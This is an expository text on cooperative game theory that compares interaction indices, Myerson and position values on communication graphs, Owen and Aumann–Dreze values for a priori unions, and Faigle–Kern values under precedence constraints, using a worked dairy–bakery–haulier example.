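The Shapley index can also be obtained by averaging over the whole cube instead of along the diagonal. Replacing every product in g by a minimum, for example pqr by the smallest of p, q and r, gives another function with the right values at the corners, called the Lovász extension. If we measure a group's interaction by switching its members on and off and average over the whole cube, the multilinear extension gives the Banzhaf index and the Lovász extension gives the Shapley index. The results differ because the average product of k independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/2ᵏ, while their average minimum is 1/(k + 1).

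Fujimoto and colleagues consider additive, symmetric indices that meet two further requirements. First, if the discrete derivatives of all groups of two to k players are never negative in a game, those groups must have non-negative indices. Single players must also have non-negative indices in games where joining never lowers a coalition's worth. Second, if a group has no effect until it is complete and then always adds the same amount, its index must be that amount, and its interaction with anyone else must be zero. They show that every index that meets these conditions for all finite sets of players is a weighted average of the S-derivative along the diagonal, with one probability distribution for each group size. In a convex game, all of these indices therefore give every pair a non-negative interaction, though its size may differ between indices.

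### When has the haulier arrived?

Another way to choose the weights is to use orders of arrival. The interaction between the dairy and the bakery is 3 if the haulier is already there and 6 if it is not. But the dairy and the bakery arrive at different moments, so "already there" can mean several things.

The Shapley interaction index treats the dairy and the bakery as one player. The haulier comes before this player in half of the orders, so the index is 4.5. Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, count everyone who comes before the later of the two. That includes the haulier in two thirds of the orders, so the chaining index is (2 × 3 + 6)/3 = 4. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, count only those who come before both. That includes the haulier in one third of the orders, so their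 index is (3 + 2 × 6)/3 = 5.

On the diagonal, these rules weight the point t by 1, 2t and 2(1 − t) respectively. A single player has only one moment of arrival, so all three rules give the Shapley value.

In terms of dividends, the chaining index of a group S with s members gives each a(T) the weight s divided by the size of T, so AB gets 6 + ⅔ × (−3) = 4. Marichal and Roubens also connect the index with the potential, the function whose marginal contributions are the Shapley values. For the three firms the potential is 6p + 4q + 3pq + 3pr − pqr. Its mixed derivative in p and q is 3 − r, which is 2 when all firms are present, and multiplying this by the number of members in AB gives 4. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) uses the derivative's value of 2 as a measure, called the Intersection Shapley value. It is the part of the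 dairy's payoff of 11 that comes from groups including the bakery, with 3 from AB and −1 from ABC.

### Recursion

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave the first axioms for the Shapley and Banzhaf indices. Three of them extend familiar axioms for payoffs:

- linearity: adding two games adds their indices, and multiplying a game by a number multiplies its indices by that number;
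- dummy player: a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount and does not interact with anyone;
- symmetry: renaming the players does not affect the indices.

Fujimoto and colleagues report that these three conditions alone imply that the index of S is a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the numbers of players involved.

A recursion axiom then defines the interaction in larger groups from that in smaller ones. The interaction between the dairy and the bakery must equal the dairy's Shapley value when the bakery is always present minus its Shapley value when the bakery is absent. With the bakery always present, the dairy adds 12 without the haulier and 15 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 13.5. Without the bakery, its Shapley value is 9. The Shapley interaction index of the pair is therefore 13.5 − 9 = 4.5.

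Grabisch and Labreuche state the axiom in terms of merging. If the dairy and the bakery merge, the new firm earns 16 alone and adds 19 when it joins the haulier, so its Shapley value is 17.5. Without the bakery, the dairy would get 9, and without the dairy, the bakery would get 4. The remaining 17.5 − 9 − 4 = 4.5 is their interaction. The gain from merging is smaller. The two firms already get 11 + 6 = 17 as separate players, so merging would raise their joint payoff by only 0.5, at the haulier's expense.

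Once we know how to value single players, recursion determines the index for larger groups. If the single players' values must add up to v(N), the result is the Shapley interaction index. The Banzhaf index instead follows from 2-efficiency, which requires that two players who merge get the sum of their separate values. The merged firm's Banzhaf value is (16 + 19)/2 = 17.5, which equals 11.25 + 6.25.

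Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursion axiom technical and "tailor-made". They replace it with a condition on partners, who are players that add nothing to any group of outsiders unless all of them join it. The condition requires the partners' interaction to equal the value of a single player who takes their place. This is easier to defend, because a group that acts only as a whole already behaves like one player. The two conditions are equivalent given linearity, symmetry and their axiom about groups that always add the same amount.

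### Two kinds of efficiency

The Shapley values of the three firms add up to 19, the worth of the grand coalition. Adding the pair interactions of 4.5, 4.5 and −1.5 gives 26.5, and adding −3 for the trio gives 23.5. The Shapley interaction index is efficient for single players, but it does not satisfy interaction efficiency, which requires the entries for single players and larger groups together to add up to the worth of the grand coalition. *Faith-Shap* notes that if the single players' entries already add up to this worth, all other entries would have to add up to 0, and in general they do not.

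An index can satisfy both recursion and interaction efficiency if it need not give single players their Shapley values. The dividends satisfy both, as long as we list every group. The difficulty arises when we list only groups up to a certain size, called the order of the index. At order 2, the two axioms together with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom leave exactly one rule. Suppose the players earn 1 if they all cooperate and nothing otherwise. With two players, recursion gives the pair the whole 1 and leaves 0 for each player. With three players, recursion gives each pair what one player gets in the two-player game, which is 0, so each player gets 1/3. With four players, each pair gets 1/3. The six pairs get 2 in total, so each player must get −1/4 for the sum to be 1. These negative values make the index a poor description of a game in which no player does any harm.

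Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore drop recursion and keep interaction efficiency. Efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom determine a unique index only at order 1, so they add an interaction distribution axiom. In a game where only a group T produces anything, this axiom gives 0 to any smaller group inside T whose size is below the order of the index. At order 2, for example, a pair's gain never counts towards its individual members. The dividend of a group larger than the order goes entirely to its subgroups of the highest permitted size, which share it equally by symmetry.

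The Shapley–Taylor index of order ℓ is therefore a(S) for groups with fewer than ℓ members. For groups with exactly ℓ members it is

Σ a(T)/binom(m, ℓ), over all T ⊇ S,

where m is the size of T and binom(m, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ players from m. At order 2 the three firms keep their own worths of 6, 4 and 0. ABC contains three pairs, so each pair gets a third of −3. The pairs have 5, 5 and −1, and the sum of all entries is 10 + 9 = 19.

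The name comes from a Taylor series that stops early and has a remainder. On the diagonal,

G(1) = G(0) + G′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t)G″(t) dt.

Here G(0) = 0 and G′(0) = 10, the sum of the firms' own worths. Since G″(t) = 24 − 18t, the integral is 9, the sum of the three pair entries. Stopping one step earlier leaves only the remainder ∫₀¹ G′(t) dt, and dividing it among the players gives the Shapley value.

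Interaction efficiency holds for each order of arrival separately. In the order A, B, C, nobody arrives before both A and B, or before both A and C, so each of those pairs has an interaction of 6. A arrives before both B and C, so their interaction is −3. Adding the firms' own worths gives 10 + 6 + 6 − 3 = 19. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, we can therefore weight the orders however we like without losing efficiency, just as we can for payoffs.

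### Fitting the whole game

Another way to shorten the list is to look for the best approximation. The Shapley value itself is one. Among all lists of payoffs that add up to v(N), it comes closest to the worths of the other coalitions, in the sense of the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. A coalition of s out of n players has a weight proportional to

(n − 1)/(binom(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

and the errors at the empty and grand coalitions must be 0. *Faith-Shap* keeps these weights and adds entries for larger groups to the approximation. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, who wrote it, prove that no other index obtained from such a fit satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and interaction efficiency.

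For a group S of s players, the Faith-Shap index of order ℓ is

a(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−s) · s/(ℓ + s) · binom(ℓ, s) · Σ a(T) · binom(m − 1, ℓ)/binom(m + ℓ − 1, ℓ + s),

where the sum runs over all T that contain S and have m > ℓ members. At order 2 this becomes much simpler. A group of m players passes on 6/(m(m + 1)) of its dividend to each pair inside it and −2(m − 2)/(m(m + 1)) to each member. A trio therefore passes on half of its dividend to each pair and −1/6 to each player. The pairs in the three-firm game get 4.5, 4.5 and −1.5, and the firms get 6.5, 4.5 and 0.5. Adding up the entries inside each coalition gives worths that are 0.5 too high for single firms, 0.5 too low for pairs and exactly right for all three.

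The n-Shapley values of Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg also repair the Shapley interactions directly. They keep the interactions for the largest permitted groups and correct those for smaller groups so that all the values sum to the worth of the full group. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), these corrections use the Bernoulli numbers. At order 2, each player's Shapley value falls by half the sum of that player's pair interactions, so the dairy gets 11 − ½(4.5 + 4.5) = 6.5. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that if the order equals the number of players, the n-Shapley values are the dividends. With three players and order 2, they are the same as the Faith-Shap values.

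| Index | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend, without ABC | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| Co-Möbius | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 28 |
| Banzhaf | 11.25 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 27.25 |
| Shapley | 11 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 26.5 |
| Chaining | 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 25 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 19 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 19 |

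The agreement on 4.5 is an accident of having only three players. The derivative 6 − 3t is a straight line, so any weighting that is symmetric around t = 1/2 has the same average. The weight that Faith-Shap gives to point t for pairs at order 2 is 6t(1 − t), which is symmetric but favours the middle. Larger groups separate the indices:

| Size of the group with the dividend | Banzhaf | Shapley | Chaining | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
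|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/10 |

The table shows the fraction of a group's dividend that each pair in the group receives, with Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap at order 2. In a 2-additive game only the first row matters, so every index gives a pair its own dividend. The indices therefore differ only in how they treat the dividends of groups of three or more players.

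### Averages and shares

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for exaggerating interactions. In their example, three players each earn 1 alone, and all three together earn an extra c. They expect each player to get 1 and each pair c/3, as in the Shapley–Taylor index. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in total. For all the values to add up to 3 + c, each single player must then get 1 − c/6, which is negative when c > 6. (The paper has 1 − c/3, which does not give this sum.) With only three players, Faith-Shap gives the same numbers, so the criticism applies to it as well.

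This criticism of the Shapley index is fair only if we read its entries as shares of a total. A pair's interaction is 0 without the third player and c with it, and the pair's entry, c/2, is the average of the two.

The same confusion arises with majority voting. Suppose three voters pass a motion if at least two of them support it. Any two voters have an interaction of 1 when the third is absent and −1 when the third is present, because the motion then needs only one of them. The Shapley index averages these two values, so it is 0 for each pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected in a game that is all about cooperation. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3, because it weights the first value twice as heavily as the second.

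*Faith-Shap* gives an example that counts against the Shapley–Taylor index. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction, so all eleven produce 11 − 55 × 0.1 = 5.5. One person alone produces nothing, so the Shapley–Taylor index of order 2 gives each worker 0. The 55 pairs then share the 5.5, and each gets +0.1, even though friction makes each pair lose 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each worker about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the 1 and −0.1 that define the game. The Shapley index gives each worker 0.5 and each pair 0. The Shapley–Taylor index does badly here because its values for single players depend only on what they produce alone, which in this game is unrepresentative of what they contribute to a group.

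Faith-Shap also has a weakness, because it can give negative entries to players who never lower a coalition's worth. If three players earn 1 together and nothing otherwise, its order-2 entries are 1/2 for each pair and −1/6 for each player. The negative entries make the approximation fit and do not mean that the players do harm. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each player 0, which is easier to explain but fits the worths of the pairs less well. It predicts a worth of 1/3 for each pair, although pairs earn nothing, while Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 for every single player and every pair.

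For the three firms, the right index depends on the decision they face. The dividend suits firms that start from scratch, and the co-Möbius value suits firms that already work together. If the haulier is equally likely to take part or not, the Banzhaf index gives the expected interaction, 4.5. The Shapley index suits firms that receive Shapley payoffs, since it measures how much the dairy's payoff depends on whether the bakery takes part. If the accounts must add up to 19 without an entry for the trio, the firms could use Shapley–Taylor if each firm's entry should be what it earns alone, or Faith-Shap if the entries should also predict the worths of smaller coalitions.

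## How do communication links and fixed groupings enter the calculation?

The dividends of the three firms rest on the assumptions that any group of firms can work together and that each firm bargains for itself. But the dairy and the haulier may have no contact except through the bakery, or the dairy and the bakery may have agreed to negotiate as a bloc. Game theorists can handle both cases while keeping all eight coalitions, whereas models with precedence constraints delete some. They lower the worths of coalitions whose members cannot reach one another, or they change who shares each dividend.

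### Cooperation along links

*Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (Myerson 2003, first published in 1977) represents the players' contacts as a graph. Each player is a point, and each link joins two players who can deal with each other directly. A coalition is connected if its members can all reach one another through links within the coalition.

Suppose the firms form the line A–B–C, with links between A and B and between B and C. The coalition AC is then disconnected, because the only route between its members passes through an outsider. Any coalition S splits into components, which are its largest connected parts. Its worth in the restricted game is what these parts earn separately:

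v_L(S) = Σ v(K), over all components K of S.

AC splits into A and C, so its worth falls from 12 to 6 + 0 = 6. The other coalitions are connected and keep their worths.

| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted worth | 6 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 19 |
| Original dividend | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Restricted dividend | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

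The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the restricted game. The dairy gets 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, the bakery 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 and the haulier 1. The bakery produces nothing extra, but it gets 2 more than its original Shapley value because the dairy and the haulier now need it to reach each other.

### Equal gains from every link

Myerson did not have to start from the Shapley value. He showed that two requirements already determine the payoffs:

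- component efficiency: the members of each component of the whole graph share exactly what that component is worth;
- fairness: removing a link changes the payoffs of the two players it joins by the same amount.

Without any links, the firms get 6, 4 and 0. If we add only the link A–B, the dairy and the bakery have 16 to share and must gain equally, so they get 9 and 7. The link B–C alone adds nothing, so the payoffs stay at 6, 4 and 0. With both links, removing A–B must lower the dairy's and the bakery's payoffs by the same amount, so the dairy gets 2 more than the bakery, as it does with B–C alone. Removing B–C must lower the bakery's and the haulier's payoffs by the same amount, so the bakery gets 7 more than the haulier, as it does with A–B alone. The only payoffs with these gaps that add up to 19 are 10, 8 and 1.

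| Links | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A–B only | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| B–C only | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| A–C only | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| line A–B–C | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| line A–C–B | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| line B–A–C, or all three links | 11 | 6 | 2 |

If B–C is cut from the line A–B–C, the bakery and the haulier each lose 1. The dairy also loses 1, but fairness only requires equal losses for the two players whose link is cut. If A–B is cut, the dairy and the bakery each lose 4 and the haulier loses 1.

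The same reasoning proves uniqueness for any graph. Suppose two rules meet both requirements but disagree on some graph, and take such a graph with the fewest links. The rules agree if we remove any link, so by fairness the difference between two linked players' payoffs is the same under both rules. The two rules' payoffs therefore differ by the same amount for every player in a component. Both rules distribute the same total within the component, so this amount is 0.

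Dividends explain why Myerson's rule is fair. Removing a link between i and j can change the worth, and therefore the dividends, only of coalitions that contain both. Since the members of a coalition share its dividend equally, i and j gain or lose the same amount. In the line A–B–C, cutting B–C reduces the dividend of ABC from 3 to 0.

*Bargaining in Networks and the Myerson Value* derives the payoff gaps from a bargaining procedure in which linked players agree on the difference between their payoffs. Exactly one division of the full surplus matches all these differences. The procedure leads to the Myerson value if the graph is a tree (a connected graph without cycles) and the underlying game is strictly convex. The three-firm game is not convex, so this result doesn't cover it.

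Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* replaces links between pairs with conferences of any size and requires each conference to benefit all its members equally. If the three firms can meet only when all of them attend, a pair earns no more than its members earn separately. The additional 9 million then comes only from the group of three, which splits it equally, and the payoffs are 9, 7 and 3 million.

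### Which dividends survive

In Myerson's restricted game, every disconnected group has a dividend of 0. AC does because its restricted worth is by definition the sum of what A and C earn alone. For a larger disconnected group S, the dividends of the groups inside its components already add up to its worth. Every other group within S has members in at least two components, so it is disconnected too. If the smaller of these disconnected groups all have dividends of 0, the dividend of S must also be 0.

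Shan and Chu (2026), in *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks*, also prove the converse, that the restriction leaves the game unchanged if every disconnected group has a dividend of 0. With the dairy in the middle, for example, the missing link between the bakery and the haulier does not change the game, because a(BC) was already 0. Both directions hold even if the graph is not a tree.

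The number of dividends that can be nonzero depends on the graph's shape. Ten players in a line have 55 connected groups, one for each choice of endpoints, so at most 55 of the 1,023 dividends are nonzero. If one player is instead linked to each of the other nine, who have no links among themselves, the graph still has nine links but many more connected groups. The central player forms a connected group with any selection of the other nine, and each of those nine also counts as a group alone, which gives 2⁹ + 9 = 521 groups, about half of the original 1,023.

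Physical connections and communication links can play different roles, as in Shan and Chu's own application, which divides motorway tolls among road segments. In the distance-based part of their model, a coalition of segments earns the revenue of every route that lies entirely within it. The dividend of a group is therefore the revenue from routes that use exactly those segments. In one of their examples, trips over segments 1 and 2 bring in 60 and trips over segments 2 and 3 bring in 30. The three segments together are worth 90 but have a dividend of 0, and sharing each dividend equally among its segments gives them 30, 45 and 15.

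Closing a segment removes the revenue of every route through it, even if drivers could reach the same destination another way. A set of segments can also have a nonzero dividend without being connected. For example, if a route charges a fixed fee for each of two bridges with a free stretch between them, only the bridges share the fees, so the pair has a nonzero dividend although the bridges are not adjacent.

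### How links move dividends

In the line A–B–C, the dividend of 6 that belonged to AC moves to ABC, because the dairy and the haulier can now produce it only with the bakery present. ABC's original dividend was −3, so its new dividend is 3.

This is an instance of a result Owen found for trees in 1986. Dietzenbacher, Borm and Hendrickx (2017) rederive it in *Decomposition of network communication games* as a special case of their own theorem. In a tree, any group R has a unique smallest connected group that contains it. The restricted dividend of S is the sum of the original dividends of all groups R whose smallest connected group is S. A connected group's restricted dividend therefore includes its own original dividend and may include those of other groups.

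The rule also gives the change in payoffs directly. The dairy and the haulier used to receive 3 each from AC. All three firms now receive 2 each from the same amount, so the dairy and the haulier each lose 1 and the bakery gains 2.

A graph with cycles can offer several smallest connected groups. Suppose a fourth firm, D, produces nothing itself but has links to both the dairy and the haulier, so that the four firms form a ring, A–B–C–D–A. Either the bakery or D can now connect the dairy and the haulier. Dietzenbacher and colleagues show that inclusion–exclusion handles such cases. The term 6u_AC becomes

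6u_ABC + 6u_ACD − 6u_ABCD,

where the last term removes the double count when both intermediaries are present. The dairy and the haulier each get 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5 from these terms, and the bakery and D get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 each. A single intermediary received 2, so competition reduces the two intermediaries' combined share to 1.

### Other divisions on the same line

The firms can still share the new dividends unequally after the worths are restricted. Herings, van der Laan and Talman replace Myerson's fairness with component fairness. Component fairness requires that when removing a link splits a component of a cycle-free graph in two, the average change in payoff is the same in both parts.

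The resulting rule, the average tree solution, makes each player in turn the root of the tree. A player receives the worth of the group consisting of itself and everyone beyond it, as seen from the root, minus the worths of the separate branches beyond it. For the three firms this gives:

| Root | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 1 |

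For each root, a group's whole restricted dividend goes to the member nearest that root. For AB, the nearest member is the bakery for two of the three roots, so the bakery gets 4 of the 6 and the dairy gets 2. Baron, Béal and colleagues (2009) derive this description in *Average tree solutions and the distribution of Harsanyi dividends* and extend the solution to graphs with cycles, where the result depends on which trees one allows. If every firm is linked to every other, trees that form a single line give the Shapley value, while trees in which the root is linked to everyone give 9, 7 and 3. This second division pays each firm its own worth plus an equal share of the remaining 9.

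The two ideas of fairness differ when the link A–B is cut. Under the average tree solution, the dairy loses 3, and the bakery and the haulier also lose an average of 3. Under the Myerson value, the dairy loses 4 and the other two lose an average of 2.5. Myerson's condition suits a link that is a deal between two firms, while component fairness is more convincing when the link joins two sides that each act for all their members.

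The position value treats the links as players. Each firm first keeps its own worth, which leaves 9 to divide. The link A–B produces 6 alone, B–C produces nothing alone, and the remaining 3 requires both links. The Shapley values of the links are therefore 7.5 and 1.5. Each link's value is split equally between the two firms it connects. Adding these shares to the firms' own worths gives A 9.75, B 8.5 and C 0.75. The bakery gets more than under the Myerson value because it belongs to both links.

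### Separate businesses or a common front

Now suppose that any two firms can deal with each other, but the dairy and the bakery belong to one group and the haulier is on its own. Game theorists call such fixed groups a priori unions. The worths don't specify what the unions are for, and two well-known values are based on different interpretations of them.

Aumann and Dreze, in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, treat the unions as separate businesses, so each union earns its own worth and no money passes between them. When this form of efficiency replaces the usual one, the other Shapley axioms again determine a unique value. The members of a group share its dividend equally if they all belong to the same union, and otherwise get nothing from it. The dairy and the bakery therefore divide their 16 into 9 and 7, and the haulier gets 0. The Myerson value gives the same result when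 A–B is the only link.

Owen's value, introduced in 1977, treats the unions as negotiating blocs within a grand coalition that still earns the full 19. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists his axioms as efficiency, additivity, the null player axiom, symmetry within unions and symmetry between unions. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with a priori unions* (2024) states that the two symmetry conditions require equal payoffs for interchangeable players in the same union and equal totals for unions that are interchangeable as wholes.

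These axioms determine how to split each dividend. In the game a(S)u_S, every union with a member in S is indispensable, so these unions are interchangeable and divide a(S) equally. Within each of them, the members who belong to S are interchangeable too and divide the union's share equally. If m unions have members in S, a player in S whose union has k members in S gets a(S)/(mk).

| Dividend | Aumann–Dreze: A | B | C | Owen: A | B | C |
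|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single firms | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| AB (6) | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | – |
| AC (6) | 0 | – | 0 | 3 | – | 3 |
| ABC (−3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Payoff | 9 | 7 | 0 | 11.25 | 6.25 | 1.5 |

Owen's value is also an average over orders of arrival, but it includes only the orders in which the members of each union arrive consecutively. This excludes ACB and BCA. In the remaining four orders, the dairy adds 6, 12, 12 and 15, an average of 11.25.

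The null player axiom excludes some rules that meet all the other conditions. One such rule gives each union half of the 19 and divides each half equally among the union's members, for payoffs of 4.75, 4.75 and 9.5. It is efficient and additive and satisfies both symmetry conditions, but it would pay 9.5 to a haulier alone in its union even if that haulier added nothing to any coalition.

The two values differ most in how they treat opportunities outside the union. Aumann and Dreze imagine each group holding its own business lunch, where the members negotiate on the assumption that their group will form. They consider it reasonable for members to cite what they could earn elsewhere, and solutions such as the core take this into account. The Aumann-Dreze value does not, because it depends only on what happens inside the group. The dairy and the haulier get 9 + 0 between them, although together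 they could earn 12.

In Owen's value, the dairy can use its relationship with the haulier to bargain against its own partner, the bakery. Their union gets 17.5 in total. If the dairy and the bakery kept their own worths of 6 and 4 and split the remaining 7.5 equally, they would get 9.75 and 7.75. The dairy gets 1.5 more than that because the union's share of the dividend of AC, which is half the dividend, or 3, goes entirely to the dairy. Owen's value assumes that members of a union bargain as one with outsiders but still bargain with one another over what each could do without the rest.

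Unions may also be built into the worths. *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025) studies firms grouped into technological sectors, in a game where a group's dividend can be nonzero only if all its members belong to one sector. In an example with ten firms, only 19 of the 1,023 dividends are nonzero.

### Merged players

*New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) defines the quotient game, in which each union is one player and a set of unions is worth what all their members earn together. If the dairy and the bakery become a single firm, its Shapley value in this game is the 17.5 calculated earlier, which leaves 1.5 for the haulier. Owen's value gives the same totals.

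The dividends show why the totals must agree. In the quotient game, the dividend of a set of unions is the sum of the original dividends of all groups with members in exactly those unions. The merged firm's own dividend is 6 + 4 + 6 = 16, and its joint dividend with the haulier is 6 + 0 − 3 = 3. The first step of Owen's rule splits each dividend equally among the unions that share it. The merger omits only the second step, which divides each union's share among its members.

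The pair's Shapley interaction index, 4.5, is what remains of the 17.5 after subtracting what each firm would get without the other. It is not a payment to the pair, and it is 0 for two firms that never affect each other, however much they earn. The index is easy to confuse with the 17.5, particularly since Forré and Jansma describe Grabisch's extension of the Shapley value to groups as defining Shapley values for intermediate coalitions.

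### Which links and unions form?

All these values take the links or the unions as given. On the line A–B–C, for example, the bakery gets 8 because the dairy and the haulier have no direct link. Adding that link would raise their payoffs by 1 each and lower the bakery's by 2. *Allocation Rules for Network Games* (2003) argues that when players can alter a network, the value of alternative networks should influence the division on the existing one. The Myerson value for the line ignores the missing link, so it suits cases in which something prevents the dairy and the haulier from forming a direct link.

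Aumann and Dreze examine the usual explanations for fixed groups and reject them as they stand. For example, a law that forbids two players to cooperate also removes their threat to do so, so it naturally belongs in the worths. Myerson's restriction treats missing communication links this way. But Aumann and Dreze also describe academics who could earn more abroad but stay home for personal reasons. Counting those reasons in salary negotiations would penalise the people most attached to their country, since they could not credibly threaten to leave. The academics might therefore agree to exclude such attachments from the bargaining, and countries would then be sensible fixed groups.

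Players may also keep a group small to protect their position. *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions* (Aumann and Myerson, 2003) gives an example in which single players earn nothing, any pair earns 60 and all three earn 72. Two players who link without the third take 30 each, although including the third would produce 12 more. If player 2 then adds a link to player 3, the Myerson value changes the payoffs from 30, 30 and 0 to 14, 44 and 14, so player 2 gains at first. But players 1 and 3 would then gain by linking directly, and everyone would end up with 24. A player who foresees this will refuse to link to player 3.

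Such a process can end in a stable graph that connects all the players but leaves out some links, as Feinberg (1998) shows with a voting game in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*.

Theories of group formation need a value as an input, because players must know what each arrangement would pay them. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, first value each player's position in a given set of groups and then ask which sets are stable. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* notes that they use Owen's value for this, while Prakash Shenoy used Aumann and Dreze's and Aumann and Myerson used Myerson's. The choice can change the prediction, even if forming a group has no effect on what outsiders can earn:

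| Grouping | Aumann–Dreze payoffs | Owen payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 11, 6, 2 | 11, 6, 2 |
| AB and C | 9, 7, 0 | 11.25, 6.25, 1.5 |
| AC and B | 9, 4, 3 | 11.25, 5.5, 2.25 |
| BC and A | 6, 4, 0 | 10.5, 6.25, 2.25 |

If the groups are separate businesses, the three firms stay together. The bakery and the haulier would each rather pair with the dairy alone, but the dairy would lose 2 either way. The bakery and the haulier would both lose by leaving without the dairy. If the groups are negotiating blocs, any two firms gain 0.25 each by uniting, because the charge of −3 is then split between two blocs instead of three firms, and the pair bears 1.5 instead of 2. Each firm gains the same from either partner, so Owen's value gives the firms a reason to pair up but no reason to choose one pair over another. If the dividend for ABC were +3, two firms would each lose 0.25 by uniting.

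## What happens when the feasible coalitions form a different partial order?

A precedence constraint removes some coalitions from the game, unlike a missing link or a fixed grouping. Suppose the bakery has lost its premises and can bake only in the dairy's building, so it can join a coalition only after the dairy has joined. B and BC can never form, so their worths drop out of the game. Six feasible coalitions remain: ∅, A, C, AB, AC and ABC.

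We can apply Möbius inversion to these six directly.

| Feasible coalition | A | C | AB | AC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 6 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Dividend | 6 | 0 | 10 | 6 | −3 |

The only non-empty coalition below AB is now A, so the dividend of AB is 16 − 6 = 10. ABC covers only AB and AC, so its formula has four terms instead of eight: 19 − 16 − 12 + 6 = −3. The bakery's original dividend of 4 is now part of AB's dividend, and BC's dividend of 0 is part of ABC's. In general, each group's original dividend is added to that of the smallest feasible coalition containing it.

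If the firms could only arrive in the order A, B, C, the feasible coalitions would form a chain with dividends of 6, 10 and 3. Each dividend would be the marginal contribution of the newest arrival, so the obvious way to divide the 19 would be to give each firm its own dividend. The weaker constraint allows several orders of arrival.

### Averaging over the feasible orders

In *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*, Faigle and Kern (1992) assign each player its average marginal contribution over the orders that the constraint allows, of which there are three here.

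| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Without the constraint, the payoffs were 11, 6 and 2. The bakery therefore gains 2 from being unable to work without the dairy, and the dairy loses 3. The constraint excludes the three orders in which the bakery comes before the dairy. In those orders, the dairy adds 12, 15 and 15, and the bakery adds only 4.

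Dividing the dividend of each coalition S among its members according to their hierarchical strength gives the same payoffs. A player's hierarchical strength in S is the fraction of feasible orders in which that player arrives after all the other members of S.

| Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (6) | 1 | – | – |
| AB (10) | 0 | 1 | – |
| AC (6) | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
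| ABC (−3) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The dairy gets 6 + 2 = 8, the bakery 10 − 2 = 8 and the haulier 4 − 1 = 3. Faigle and Kern require, as an axiom, that the members' payoffs in the unanimity game of S be proportional to their hierarchical strengths. Their value is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) points out that Shapley's symmetry axiom is too weak to replace it. In our example, no two firms are interchangeable, because swapping any two would break the rule that the bakery follows the dairy. Symmetry therefore does not determine how to share even the dividend of AC.

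*Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) uses the value to divide the information that several variables carry about another variable. The players are the variables and their combinations, and a combination can join only after the variables in it. With two variables, the pair always joins last, so its share is the information the two carry together minus the amounts added in the earlier steps.

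The value is awkward as a standard of fairness because it gives the whole dividend of AB to the bakery, since the dairy can never arrive after it. Similarly, if one builder lays a foundation, another builds a house on it, and only the finished house is worth anything, the second builder gets the full price and the first gets nothing, although neither could have earned anything without the other.

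Stern and Tettenhorst give a similar example with gloves. One player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the left glove would normally get two thirds of a dollar. If that player is not allowed to arrive first, the left glove always completes a pair, and its owner gets the whole dollar.

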